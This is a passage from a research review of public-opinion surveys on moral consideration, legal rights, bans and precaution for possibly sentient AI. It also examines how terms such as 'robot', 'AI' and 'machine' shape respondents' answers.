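Strength of feeling differed even more. For animals, 73% agreed strongly, compared with 16% for AI systems with subjective experience.

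Support doubled when the AI had subjective experience, so experience matters to people, but it can't be the only thing that matters. Rivers and companies have no experiences, yet the environment received as much support as animals, and companies received slightly more than an AI that can feel. Some respondents probably ignored the words "for their own sake" and thought about what rivers and businesses do for people. If so, some of the support for AI may also reflect concern for human benefit.

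In the 2021 AIMS data, people who gave more moral consideration to animals or the environment tended to give more to AIs as well, and vegans gave AIs more than other respondents did. This suggests that people don't generally see concern for AIs and concern for animals as rivals, but these correlations don't show that caring about one leads people to care about the other.

### Who should the law protect, and who may sue?

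*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) asked specifically about the law. The researchers recruited 1,069 US adults through Prolific's "representative sample" option and analysed the answers of the 1,061 who passed an attention check. Participants considered nine groups, including sentient AI, which was described as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

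Participants rated how much their country's legal system protects each group's welfare now, and how much it should, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). Welfare had the same broad definition that Dreksler and colleagues later used.

Participants then said which of the groups include "at least some 'persons'" for the purposes of legal protection. In a question about legal standing, they also said which groups "should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases". For both questions they could reject the idea, lean against it, lean towards it, accept it, or choose an answer such as "it depends" or "question unclear". The last two columns of the table show the share of all answers that accepted or leaned towards the idea.

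| Group | Law protects now (0–100) | Law should protect (0–100) | Includes "persons" | May sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Humans not yet born, next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| Humans outside the country | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
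| Humans more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI ranked last for current protection, personhood and standing, and second to last for desired protection, just above corporations. Dreksler and colleagues also found AI that can feel and companies close together, using a different answer scale in a different year, so this part of the ranking seems fairly reliable.

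Answers varied widely around the average of 50. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 31 points, slightly more than if the answers had been spread evenly over the whole scale. Some people wanted the law to do almost nothing for a sentient AI and others wanted it to do nearly everything possible, so the average doesn't show that the typical participant wanted a middling amount of protection.

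In Martínez and Winter's study, participants wanted protection for sentient AI to rise by 26 points, less than they wanted for six of the other eight groups. The increase for the environment was 44 points. Martínez and Winter emphasize that desired protection for sentient AI was about twice as high as perceived current protection, a higher ratio than for nearly any other group. They suggest that people may see sentient AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups. This gives the ratio too much weight, because the same increase in points produces a higher ratio when the starting point is low. The starting point is also odd, because participants had to rate how well the law now protects something that may not exist.

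The personhood answers are also hard to interpret. Corporations are already persons in law, but only 54% of participants said that they include persons, the same share as for the environment. For unions, the figure was 75%. Many participants evidently didn't have the legal concept in mind. Some may have thought that a union includes persons because people belong to it, which is a sensible answer to the question as worded. An AI has no members, so the comparison with unions and corporations probably makes support for AI personhood look lower than it should.

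Law professors answered very differently from the public. Martínez and Winter cite a survey of more than 500 US law professors, of whom about 6% counted some artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. The wording was almost identical, except that the professors read about "artificially intelligent beings" and the public about AI that can feel. Martínez and Winter think the results differ mainly because lawyers and laypeople understand "person" differently, since the two surveys also diverged on other groups. That seems to me only partly right, because the mention of feeling could also have led more of the public to count AI as persons.

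### Granting respect and refusing rights

Given the AIMS figures, roughly a third of the people with opinions must have agreed with the statement about respect but not the one about legal rights. A person can consistently think that a sentient AI matters and not want to put people under legal obligations to it. Respect, as the statement words it, means an attitude or perhaps good manners, and nobody can enforce it in court. A legal right is a claim that someone else has to satisfy. If an AI had a right to keep running, its owner would have to keep paying for the electricity, and a judge could order the owner to do so.

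Martínez and Winter's results show that people separate concern from legal powers for other groups too. Participants wanted strong legal protection for people who will be born in the next 100 years, with an average of 70, but only 44% would let them sue. The reason is presumably practical, since people who don't exist yet can't hire a lawyer and others would have to guess what they want. Participants wanted less protection for corporations than for any other group, but two thirds would let them sue. So the share who would let a sentient AI sue, 35%, doesn't measure how many people care what happens to it.

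The political results fit the same pattern. Liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to say that some sentient AI systems are persons, but the two groups did not differ significantly on standing, the right to sue. Martínez and Winter infer that compassion plays a smaller part in judgments about standing. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* they conclude that, if lawmakers should follow public opinion at all, they should give sentient AI more protection by some means other than personhood or standing. An anti-cruelty law that a public authority enforces would be one such means, though Martínez and Winter did not ask about it.

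People may also refuse rights out of fear. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Someone who holds that view has a reason to deny such a system autonomy even if they sympathise with it.

People can consistently support respect for AIs without supporting binding protections, but if sentient AIs ever exist, respect alone might do very little for them. Pauketat and colleagues compare this position to how people treat farmed animals, whose feelings they acknowledge without giving them the protection this implies.

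### Does "respect" mean anything?

The 71% may have agreed with the statement because it commits them to so little. "Respect" is a vague and pleasant word, and it is awkward to say that something that can suffer doesn't deserve any. Pauketat and colleagues note that words such as "respect" and "torture" may have drawn socially acceptable answers, and that people taking a survey about sentient AI may have got into the habit of agreeing.

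More than half of respondents (55.7%) agreed that robots/AIs deserve respect even when the statement didn't say they were sentient. It seems unlikely that so many people feel moral concern for a category that includes factory robots and problem-solving programs, so some probably meant that people should handle machines properly or not be rude to them.

Agreement is also lower when people are told what respect involves. Dreksler and colleagues specified that the AI should be treated "the same as other people", and 49% agreed. That is 22 points below the AIMS result, but the gap halves to 11 points when neutral and "don't know" answers are excluded, because 60% of those who took a side agreed. The remaining gap may arise because some people endorse respect only when it is left undefined, or because the surveys used different samples and definitions.

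The word may have had a similar effect on personhood. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 50.4% agreed that "We must respect their personhood" if large language models develop the capacity to suffer. In Martínez and Winter's survey, 33% said that "at least some" sentient AI systems are persons, which should have been an easy standard to meet. The AIMS percentage excludes people with no opinion, which widens the gap, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain all 17 points.

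Vagueness can't fully explain which statements people agreed with, though. "Moral circle" is at least as vague as "respect", and fewer than half agreed with the statement that used it. The item on physical damage is fairly specific, yet 65% agreed with it. In the supplement, 67.9% agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models that can suffer, and 56.9% agreed that people must pay more attention to their welfare. Anthis and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lima and colleagues in which people opposed most of eleven possible rights for AI but made an exception for protection from cruel treatment.

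A habit of agreeing may have inflated the figures for every statement in the AIMS table, because agreeing always favours the AI, but it doesn't explain why legal rights are so much less popular than respect either. Most respondents in 2021 also agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". That view is compatible with treating them respectfully, but people who agreed with nearly everything would also have endorsed it.

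None of these researchers randomly assigned people to a vague or a specific version of the respect item, so we can't tell how many of the 71% would stop agreeing if the wording were specific. The 60% from Dreksler and colleagues is a reasonable guess at how many would still agree if respect meant equal treatment. The majority against cruelty is more certain. Without the respect item, there would still be a 27-point fall between physical damage and legal rights.

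### Which systems are these answers about?

Nearly all of these questions assume that the AI can feel, so they don't measure support for protecting the systems people use now. Someone could support legal rights for every sentient AI and still want no change in how people treat ChatGPT, because they think no current AI is sentient.

In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 19% of respondents thought that some current AI is sentient, and 38% would grant sentient AIs legal rights. So at most 19% could want legal rights for an existing system because they think it is sentient. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 7% would hold both. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since people who think some AI is sentient are likely to be more sympathetic to AIs.

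The statements about all AIs don't solve the problem, because the survey's definition of robots/AIs covers future systems and virtual copies of human brains. The 27% who would grant legal rights to robots/AIs in general may have been picturing any of these.

Dreksler and colleagues' item on AI without subjective experience is the closest to a question about present systems, at least for the many people who think today's systems have none. The 22% who would protect such a system's welfare for its own sake may believe that something can have interests without having experiences, or they may have answered loosely. The item is about welfare in general and no particular product, so it doesn't show how many people would support any given protection for a chatbot they have used.

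## Support for precaution, and what the word covers

Most of the protections that people would grant an AI depend on the assumption that it can feel. People who build or use a real system may never know whether it can, so they also have to decide how to act without knowing. The public can look very cautious on this question. Dreksler and colleagues found that 85% of the US public want developers to adopt safeguards now. In a policy post about the 2023 AIMS supplement, the Sentience Institute suggested that people may have developed "something of a precautionary principle" towards advanced AI.

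Whether most people favour precaution about AI sentience depends on which of three things the word means:

- Not creating AI that might be sentient. A developer who can't rule out that a model would suffer doesn't build it.
- Protecting AI in case it is sentient. The developer builds the model but avoids treating it in ways that would be cruel if it could feel.
- Protecting humans from such AI. The developer limits what the model can do and keeps the power to retrain it or switch it off.

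Protecting AI can conflict with protecting humans. Retraining a model is a sensible safety measure for someone worried about people, but in the main 2023 AIMS survey, 45% of those with an opinion said it was wrong to re-program a sentient AI without its consent. A single figure for support for "precaution" could therefore include people who want opposite things.

### What each statement would have people do

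The table sorts the main survey statements by the kind of precaution they describe. To make the surveys easier to compare, the percentages leave out people who gave no opinion and, in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, those who chose the neutral answer.

| Kind of precaution | Statement | Survey | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not creating it | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." | AIMS main 2023 | 61.5% |
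| Not creating it | "Governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience." | Dreksler and colleagues | 43% |
| Not creating it | "AI developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience." | Dreksler and colleagues | 57% |
| Not creating it | Developers should "actively try to avoid building" such systems | Dreksler and colleagues | 63% |
| Protecting AI | Support for "safeguards on scientific research practices that protect the wellbeing of sentient robots/AIs" | AIMS main 2023 | 65.2% |
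| Protecting AI | Support for a global ban on "applications that put the welfare of robots/AIs at risk" | AIMS main 2023 | 56.0% |
| Protecting humans | "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." | AIMS supplement 2023 | 62.9% |
| Protecting humans | Support for a global ban on data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans" | AIMS supplement 2023 | 64.4% |
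| Protecting humans | "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." | AIMS supplement 2023 | 71.0% |
| Unclear | Governments should regulate AI with subjective experience now | Dreksler and colleagues | 80% |
| Unclear | Developers should adopt safeguards now | Dreksler and colleagues | 95% |

None of these statements mentions uncertainty about whether an AI can feel. The bans cover sentient AI, a narrower category than AI that might be sentient. The research safeguards likewise protect AI already known to be sentient. The statement about risky applications comes closest to protecting AI just in case it can feel, because it covers all robots/AIs and refers to risk, but it presupposes that they have a welfare to put at risk.

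The statements under "protecting humans" are there because the supplement included them in its questions about risk and safety. None of them mentions sentience. The responses show majority support for restraining advanced AI in general, but someone could agree with every statement while thinking that machines will never feel anything.

### One ban, two figures for 2023

Published accounts of AIMS give the share of Americans who supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023 as either 62% or 69%. Both figures are correct, since the main survey found 61.5% and the supplement found 69.5%. Anthis and colleagues use the higher figure in their abstract, while Pauketat and colleagues use the lower one when they describe the trend. The Sentience Institute's post gives the supplement's result as 69% in one place and 70% in another, presumably because 69.5 can be rounded up or down.

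The choice of 2023 survey determines whether support appears to have risen or fallen. In late 2024, support was 66% in the main AIMS sample and 57% in a parallel sample from Prolific. The 66% figure is 3 or 4 points lower than in the 2023 supplement, but 4 or 5 points higher than in the main 2023 survey.

The main surveys are the better comparison because they asked nearly the same questions in nearly the same setting each time. Support for the ban was 57.7% in 2021, 61.5% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the change from one wave to the next is a little over 4 points, so neither increase is convincing alone. The total rise of about 8 points is roughly twice that margin, so support has probably grown since 2021. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends in the series, and three waves can't show whether the rise will continue.

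The sentience ban was one of several that AIMS asked about in 2023:

| Development to ban | Main 2023 | Supplement 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentience in robots/AIs | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | not asked | 64.4% |
| Smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence | not asked | 62.9% |

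All three bans that appeared in both surveys were more popular in the supplement, by 5 points for the two about altering humans and by 8 for the ban on sentience. The supplement's respondents were apparently more willing to support bans in general, not just the one on sentience.

Respondents were at least as willing to ban hybrids and enhanced humans as to ban sentient AI, and a wish to spare machines from suffering wouldn't explain a ban on enhanced humans. The surveys didn't define either term, so some people may have been picturing cyborgs from films. In its post, the Sentience Institute presumes that respondents weren't thinking of hearing aids or prosthetic limbs, and suggests that support for these bans might reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky.

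### When a ban is one option among several

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban. In May 2024, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. The researchers point out the contrast with AIMS.

Part of the gap comes from the neutral and "don't know" answers, since excluding them raises support from 31% to 43%. The source of the sample may explain some of the rest, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited through Prolific, where support for the AIMS ban was 57% later that year. A gap of about 14 points remains between the two Prolific samples.

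The other statements shown alongside the ban may explain the remaining gap. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person a random seven of fourteen statements, which also covered discouraging, regulating and adding safeguards to such systems. People who could express concern by supporting regulation had less need to endorse a ban. In AIMS, most of the policy statements about building sentient AI proposed bans. The surveys' different definitions may also contribute to the gap, and nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

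In the Dreksler survey, support depended on who would have to act. While 31% wanted governments to ban these systems, 41% agreed that developers should never build them, and 31% disagreed with that second statement. Respondents were randomly assigned the statement they saw, and the 10-point gap in support is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Some people evidently think developers would be wrong to build such an AI but don't want the law to stop them, a distinction people also make about lying and adultery.

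The mildest version was that developers should try to avoid building such systems, for example by finding out which training techniques are "most likely" to lead to subjective experience and not using them. This comes closest to avoiding AI that *might* be sentient, since developers would be acting on likelihoods. Of the public, 44% agreed and 26% disagreed.

A ban on sentient AI would be hard to enforce without also restricting systems that only might be sentient. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it is that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of failing to notice. A government that wanted to be sure of preventing sentient AI would have to forbid many systems that are not sentient, possibly including products that supporters of the ban use every week. None of the ban questions mentioned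 this consequence.

### Safeguards for whom?

Eighty-five percent of respondents agreed that developers should now "implement safeguards to avoid the harms and risks that could result" from developing and deploying AI systems with subjective experience, and only 4% disagreed. This is the strongest apparent evidence that the public supports precaution.

The statement doesn't specify who might be harmed. Respondents could agree with it whether they were thinking of an AI in constant pain, an AI that turns against its makers, or lonely people who fall in love with a chatbot. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and that their results can't separate concern for humans from concern for AI systems.

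The neighbouring statements may have led people to think about human safety. Two of the fourteen concerned how such systems would affect or treat humanity, and none mentioned harm to an AI. But the questions about the moral treatment of AI came in a separate block, and the blocks appeared in random order, so many respondents had already considered whether an AI should have legal protection from mistreatment. The questionnaire could have been explicit, as it was in its example of an imagined tech company, where the "safeguards" were there to make painful experiences for the AI less likely.

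The figure also doesn't show that people think the matter is urgent. 60% agreed with a contradictory statement, that developers should adopt safeguards *only* once such systems exist or are about to, "but not before". If 85% of a population supports safeguards now and 60% supports them only later, at least 45% must agree with both statements. Respondents were randomly assigned to the statements, so the two groups should be similar enough for this arithmetic to hold roughly.

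People who saw the later version probably agreed because they wanted safeguards and skipped over the part about timing. Timing still mattered, since 63% strongly agreed with safeguards now, compared with 41% for safeguards later. But much of the 85% looks like support for safeguards of any kind at any time, because it is hard to think of a reason to oppose avoiding harm when the statement mentions no downside.

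The question about regulation also did not specify what kind. Two thirds of the public (66%) wanted governments to regulate these systems now, and 17% disagreed, but regulation could mean a duty to treat the AI well, a duty to keep it under control, or a licence that few companies could get. People distinguished better between early and late regulation than between early and late safeguards, as only 40% agreed that governments should wait until such systems exist or soon will. The 66% is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that people want early action.

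### How sure people want to be before they protect an AI

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is enough reason to reduce the risks to an AI's welfare. To test whether the public agrees, a survey would have to describe an AI that might be able to suffer, explain that nobody knows whether it can, and ask what people should do. Dreksler and colleagues say that public views on how to handle this uncertainty need more research.

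One survey measured support for precaution indirectly, by asking people how confident they would need to be before granting an AI moral consideration. The median answer was 67%, but about a quarter of the public answered 40% or less, and another quarter answered 83% or more.

Most people don't demand certainty, as Dreksler and colleagues emphasise, but a standard of 67% is not very precautionary either. People install smoke alarms and buy flood insurance for risks far below 40%. Even the public's median forecast for 2034, a 30% chance, is lower than most respondents would require.

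The answer scale may have made people look more demanding than they are. The slider had seven labels running from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". If the labels were evenly spaced, "moderately confident" would have been at 67 and "very confident" at 83, which are exactly the median and the upper quartile. Many people may have picked a phrase that sounded reasonable rather than a probability. Someone who chose "moderately confident" wouldn't necessarily be willing to ignore a 30% chance of torture.

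Granting "moral consideration" is also a fairly large commitment. Someone who wants to be 67% sure before counting an AI's interests might stop a distressing test on a much weaker suspicion if doing so required no sacrifice. The required confidence should depend on how much sacrifice the protection involves, which wasn't specified in this question. So the 67% is evidence that most people don't hold a strong precautionary principle about AI welfare, but it doesn't show that they would refuse precautions that require little sacrifice.

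### Concern, fear or both

Two people can support a ban on sentient AI for opposite reasons. One may expect companies to work such systems without rest, copy them and delete them, and think it would be kindest never to create them. According to the Sentience Institute's post, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has similarly called for a moratorium until 2050 because he believes the technology risks creating new forms of suffering. Another supporter may worry that an AI with feelings will act on its own wishes at people's expense.

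One person can hold both views. A sentient AI may have reason to resist people who mistreat it, so anyone who expects mistreatment has grounds to fear resistance. Other supporters hold neither view. Some may think humans should not create minds. Others may believe a sentient AI would have a claim to protection and want to avoid that obligation. The Sentience Institute's post adds that people may want to keep sentience distinctively human, or may prefer things as they are.

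The compassionate motive has some basis. Anthis and colleagues asked people to imagine a world in which sentient AI was widespread, then rate several predictions from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 for using AIs in scientific and medical research, 3.2 for exploiting their labour and 2.8 for treating them cruelly. On average, then, respondents leaned towards expecting exploitation but not cruelty.

Even the research team has placed the ban in different categories. AIMS combines the bans on AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into an index of "caution". In their report on the main 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues classed this index as practical moral consideration, which they defined as actions or policies that might "benefit sentient AIs". In their report on the supplement, they grouped the same bans with existential risk and safety, and described the index as caution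 towards AI developments.

The correlations favour the second reading. In the supplement, people who scored higher on caution also tended to see AI as more threatening and as a greater risk to human existence. They tended to score lower on concern for the treatment of AIs and for language models that can suffer, and on positive feelings towards AI and trust in it. Supporters of a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs tended to be less cautious and less worried about risk. If most people backed the bans for the sake of AI, more cautious people should have shown more concern for AIs.

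A tendency to agree with every statement can't explain the negative correlation, because people who do this score high on both caution and concern, which pushes the correlation up. The true correlation may therefore be more strongly negative than the published one.

Many people can support both a ban on sentient AI and welfare standards for it, even if the two views are negatively correlated. Suppose that 62 of 100 people support the ban and 38 don't. If 32 of the supporters (52%) and 26 of the others (68%) want welfare standards, the correlation is negative, but about half of the ban's supporters hold both views.

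In the main 2023 survey, 61.5% supported the ban and 76.4% said that torturing sentient AIs is wrong, so at least about 38% held both views. A large share of the ban's supporters therefore think a sentient AI could be wronged, though this doesn't prove that they support the ban for the AI's sake.

Pauketat and colleagues read the correlations as a possible trade-off, in which attention to the dangers of AI could reduce moral consideration for it. They say that only experiments could establish this. A simpler explanation is that people who like AI trust it, want it treated well and see no need for bans, while people who dislike it feel the reverse. In that case, concern about danger and moral consideration need not affect each other. The results for the index of perceived mind in language models fit this explanation. People who scored high on it were less cautious and felt less threatened,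 but the index includes desirable abilities such as "being friendly with humans" and "maintaining human-safe goals", and anyone who credits a machine with those has little reason to fear it.

A split ballot could separate the motives better than correlations can. Some respondents would read that the sentient AI could not harm people, others would read that it would be treated well, and a control group would read neither. If reading that the AI was harmless lowered support for the ban more than reading that it would be treated well, fear would be the more important reason.

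## What the system is called: machine, robot, AI, chatbot

AIMS asked people about banning sentience in "robots/AIs", while Dreksler and colleagues asked about banning "AI systems" with subjective experience. Someone who pictures a humanoid when reading "robot" and software when reading "AI system" might answer the two questions differently for that reason alone.

Two nouns may name two different things, so it is often hard to tell whether the noun itself changed people's answers. If people answered differently about "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI's best-known chatbot", that would be a wording effect, because both names refer to the same product. But a robot vacuum cleaner and a chatbot are different objects, and a person who cares more about one may be reacting to the object rather than the word. The same problem applies to the AIMS finding that twice as many people think some current AI is sentient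 as think ChatGPT is.

### The nouns in the questionnaires

The last column of the table is guesswork, since none of these surveys asked respondents what they were picturing.

| Survey | Word for the system | What it may call to mind |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, most items | "robots/AIs" | A body, since "robots" comes first |
| AIMS supplement, some items | "large language models", "ChatGPT" | A technical category; a product |
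| Dreksler and colleagues | "AI systems" | Software, perhaps a tool at work |
| Martínez and Winter | Sentient artificial intelligence | A mind, with or without a body |
| Law professors' survey | "artificially intelligent beings" | A creature or a person |
| Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT | A product that many people have used |

Researchers also use other terms. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, a 2025 paper, participants judged a hypothetical "smart artificial assistant" named Corion. Pauketat (2021), in *The Terminology of Artificial Sentience*, lists many more terms and argues, without experimental evidence, that the choice could affect how much moral consideration people give. She prefers "artificial sentience" as a general term, partly because it draws attention to the entities that would deserve consideration. That may suit an advocate, but in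 a survey question it would presuppose sentience, which many respondents doubt.

"Digital minds" has the same drawback. Pauketat (2026) defines them in *2025 End of Year Summary* as digital systems that "appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion, and agency". If the definition left out "appear", respondents would read in the question that the system has a mind before saying whether they think it does.

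### What people associate with each word

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested ten terms that researchers use for systems that make or support decisions. The researchers randomly gave each of 397 participants one term and no description of the system. Participants then rated statements such as "[assigned term] has desires" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

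The "mind" column below averages eight statements, including ones about having a mind, intentions, free will, beliefs, emotions and desires. None mentions consciousness, though one mentions conscientiousness.

| Term | Mind | Has a clear picture or shape | Humans can control it | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 2.89 | 3.52 | 2.98 |
| Decision support system | 2.33 | 2.05 | 3.37 | 2.55 |
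| Machine learning | 2.09 | 2.15 | 3.38 | 2.79 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 2.41 | 3.69 | 3.26 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 2.43 | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.46 | 3.93 | 2.54 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 2.65 | 3.64 | 3.46 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 2.91 | 3.91 | 3.80 |
| Technical system | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 4.34 |

People found a robot easier to picture than artificial intelligence but rated it as having less of a mind. The mind ratings differed by about half a point, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Judging by the published standard errors, that difference is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for swapping one term. The average for "artificial intelligence" was still below the midpoint of 3, so people mostly disagreed that it has a mind, though less firmly than they did for "robot".

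The high score for "decision support system" is odd, since the term sounds like office software. Many participants didn't know it well, and people who are unsure what something is may choose answers closer to the middle.

This study can't isolate the effect of wording because participants received only the term. Most people think of a computer and an artificial intelligence as different things, and can reasonably judge one more likely to have beliefs than the other. The study does show what people associate with each term when a questionnaire doesn't explain it. AIMS defined "robots/AIs" on every page where the term came up, so the choice of term probably had less influence there. Langer and colleagues similarly suggest that terms matter more when people have little other information.

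Most participants lived in the United Kingdom. The results may also be out of date, because the researchers published the study before ChatGPT existed, and "artificial intelligence" may well bring a chatbot to mind more often now.

In *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020) measured people's feelings about 25 technology terms. People tended to see familiar technologies as good, advanced ones as less good, and physical ones as more powerful. The term used for a system can therefore change how much people like it without changing how much of a mind they think it has.

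### No direct test of "machine"

No published experiment seems to swap "machine" for "AI", "robot" or "computer" in a question about consciousness, moral concern or rights, though one may have gone unnoticed. None seems to test "digital mind" this way either. Langer and colleagues tested "machine learning", but that term names a technique, so their results for it can't be applied to "machine".

The nearest evidence is that four other plain technical terms, "computer", "technical system", "computer program" and "automated system", had the lowest scores for mind. If "machine" would score similarly, fewer people would say yes to "Could a machine be conscious?" than to the same question about an AI.

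That prediction is uncertain because "machine" covers everything from toasters to science-fiction robots, and people may think of different examples depending on the rest of the sentence. Pauketat points out that writers also use the word as a modifier, as in "machine intelligence", which may have different associations from the noun.

Even if calling a system a "machine" reliably made people see less mind in it, that wouldn't show that the word lowers support for protection. In most questions about protection, respondents are told to assume that the system can feel, and the word may matter much less once they accept that.

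### One system under several names

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues came closer to changing only the word. They gave 622 people a short description of a decision at work and varied who or what made it: a manager, "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", an "automated system", a "computer program", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". The decision was either how to assign maintenance work in a factory or how to rate an employee's performance from recordings of customer calls.

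For the performance review, trust averaged 2.5 out of 7 when the system was called artificial intelligence, 3.0 when it was called a robot and 3.7 when it was called a sophisticated statistical model. Trust in the manager averaged 4.6. The job was the same each time, so the term must have made a difference, although people may have imagined a different technology for each term.

The pattern didn't carry over to the factory, where the statistical model was the least trusted of the six systems, at 4.6, while artificial intelligence scored 4.9. A term's effect on trust can depend on the setting, which is a reason not to assume that "robot" or "machine" always moves moral judgments in one direction.

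Langer and colleagues argue that the choice of term can determine whether a study replicates. An earlier study, which used the word "algorithm", had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and a system that assigned work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference with "robot" or "computer program", but they did with the other four terms. This gives their argument less support than it seems to, because one of those four terms was "algorithm", so something besides the term must have differed between the studies. Average trust was also only 0.2 points lower for "artificial intelligence" than for "robot", even though only "artificial intelligence" differed significantly from the manager.

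The term had no significant effect on how well people thought the system would do thirteen tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather, compared with a human. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to treat every system simply as "not a human". If so, the term may also matter less in surveys that ask about AI alongside humans and animals, as several of the surveys on moral consideration do.

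### Rights for "AI programs" and for "robots"

Only one of these experiments varied the noun in questions about rights. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, about eleven possible rights. Some participants read statements about "AI programs" and others about "robots", for example "Robots should receive payment for their work."

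The noun did not significantly affect average support, either at first (p = 0.231) or when participants answered again after reading some information about legal personhood (p = 0.678).

A null result is only informative if the sample was large enough to reveal an effect. Suppose that half of the participants got each noun:

- The standard error of the difference, in standard deviations, is √(1/635 + 1/635), or about 0.056.
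- A p-value of 0.231 corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 standard errors, or 0.07 standard deviations.
- The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.056, or about 0.11.

The true difference is therefore unlikely to be larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. That is small compared with the gap of roughly 0.9 between "artificial intelligence" and "robot" in the mind ratings that Langer and colleagues collected.

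The two results don't necessarily conflict. Lima and colleagues wrote "AI programs", and the word "program" may have removed much of the impression of a mind that "AI" creates. In Langer and colleagues' ratings, "computer program" was close to "robot". A robot's body may also have made up for the weaker impression of a mind, since some people find it easier to sympathise with something they can picture being hurt. The average also covers eleven quite different rights, so "robots" could have gained support on some and lost it on others.

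Lima and colleagues meant "robot" to refer to a system with a physical body and "AI program" to refer to one without. Their result therefore suggests that neither the word nor the body much affected support for rights in general, at least in 2020, but calling the system "fully autonomous" raised support slightly.

### Different systems under one name

A noun can also hide differences between the things it covers. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26, with a name, a two-sentence description and a picture. They rated how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much moral concern it deserved, both from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the two answers into a score for moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

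Of the 14 AI systems, the Roomba vacuum cleaner had the lowest score, 18, and Jennie, a robotic puppy, had the highest, 36, even though both were described as robotic.

This complicates any survey that asks about "robots" in general. If everyone pictured a Roomba, the average would be about 18. If half of them pictured Jennie instead, it would be about 27, even though neither the wording nor anyone's moral views had changed. A news story about robot pets in the week before a survey might shift the result.

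Ratings of moral patiency did not differ significantly between the study's three chatbots (ChatGPT, the companion app Replika and the mental-health app Wysa), even though people use them for very different purposes. Participants did see clear differences between four other systems, all described as "a computer program". For example, they rated Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, as considerably better able to plan and control itself than the image generator DALL-E.

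These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a system's name, because the descriptions and pictures changed along with it. To test the name alone, researchers could call Jennie a "robotic puppy" for some participants and a "machine that looks like a puppy" for others, while keeping her picture and the rest of her description the same.

Every AI system in the study scored above a rock, which scored 12, but well below an ant, the lowest-scoring animal. Choosing a more sympathetic example of AI could double the rating, but would not bring it close to any animal's.

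AIMS has a similar limitation. The main 2023 survey asked about moral concern for eleven kinds of AI, and Pauketat and colleagues found that the kind of AI accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. "Machine-like cleaning robots" got about as much concern as virtual avatars, and human-like robots got more. But the human-like robots were companions or shop workers, so they differed from the cleaning robots in job as well as label, and the survey can't isolate the effect of the word "machine".

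### Human-like language around the noun

The verbs writers use can also make a system seem more or less like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) tested this with 815 US adults from Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of edited articles and then answered again.

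The articles covered either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Each topic had one version that described the systems in human-like terms and a plainer one. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plainer one had "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

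Hou and colleagues measured thirteen outcomes, covering responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and the overall effect of AI on society. They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect.

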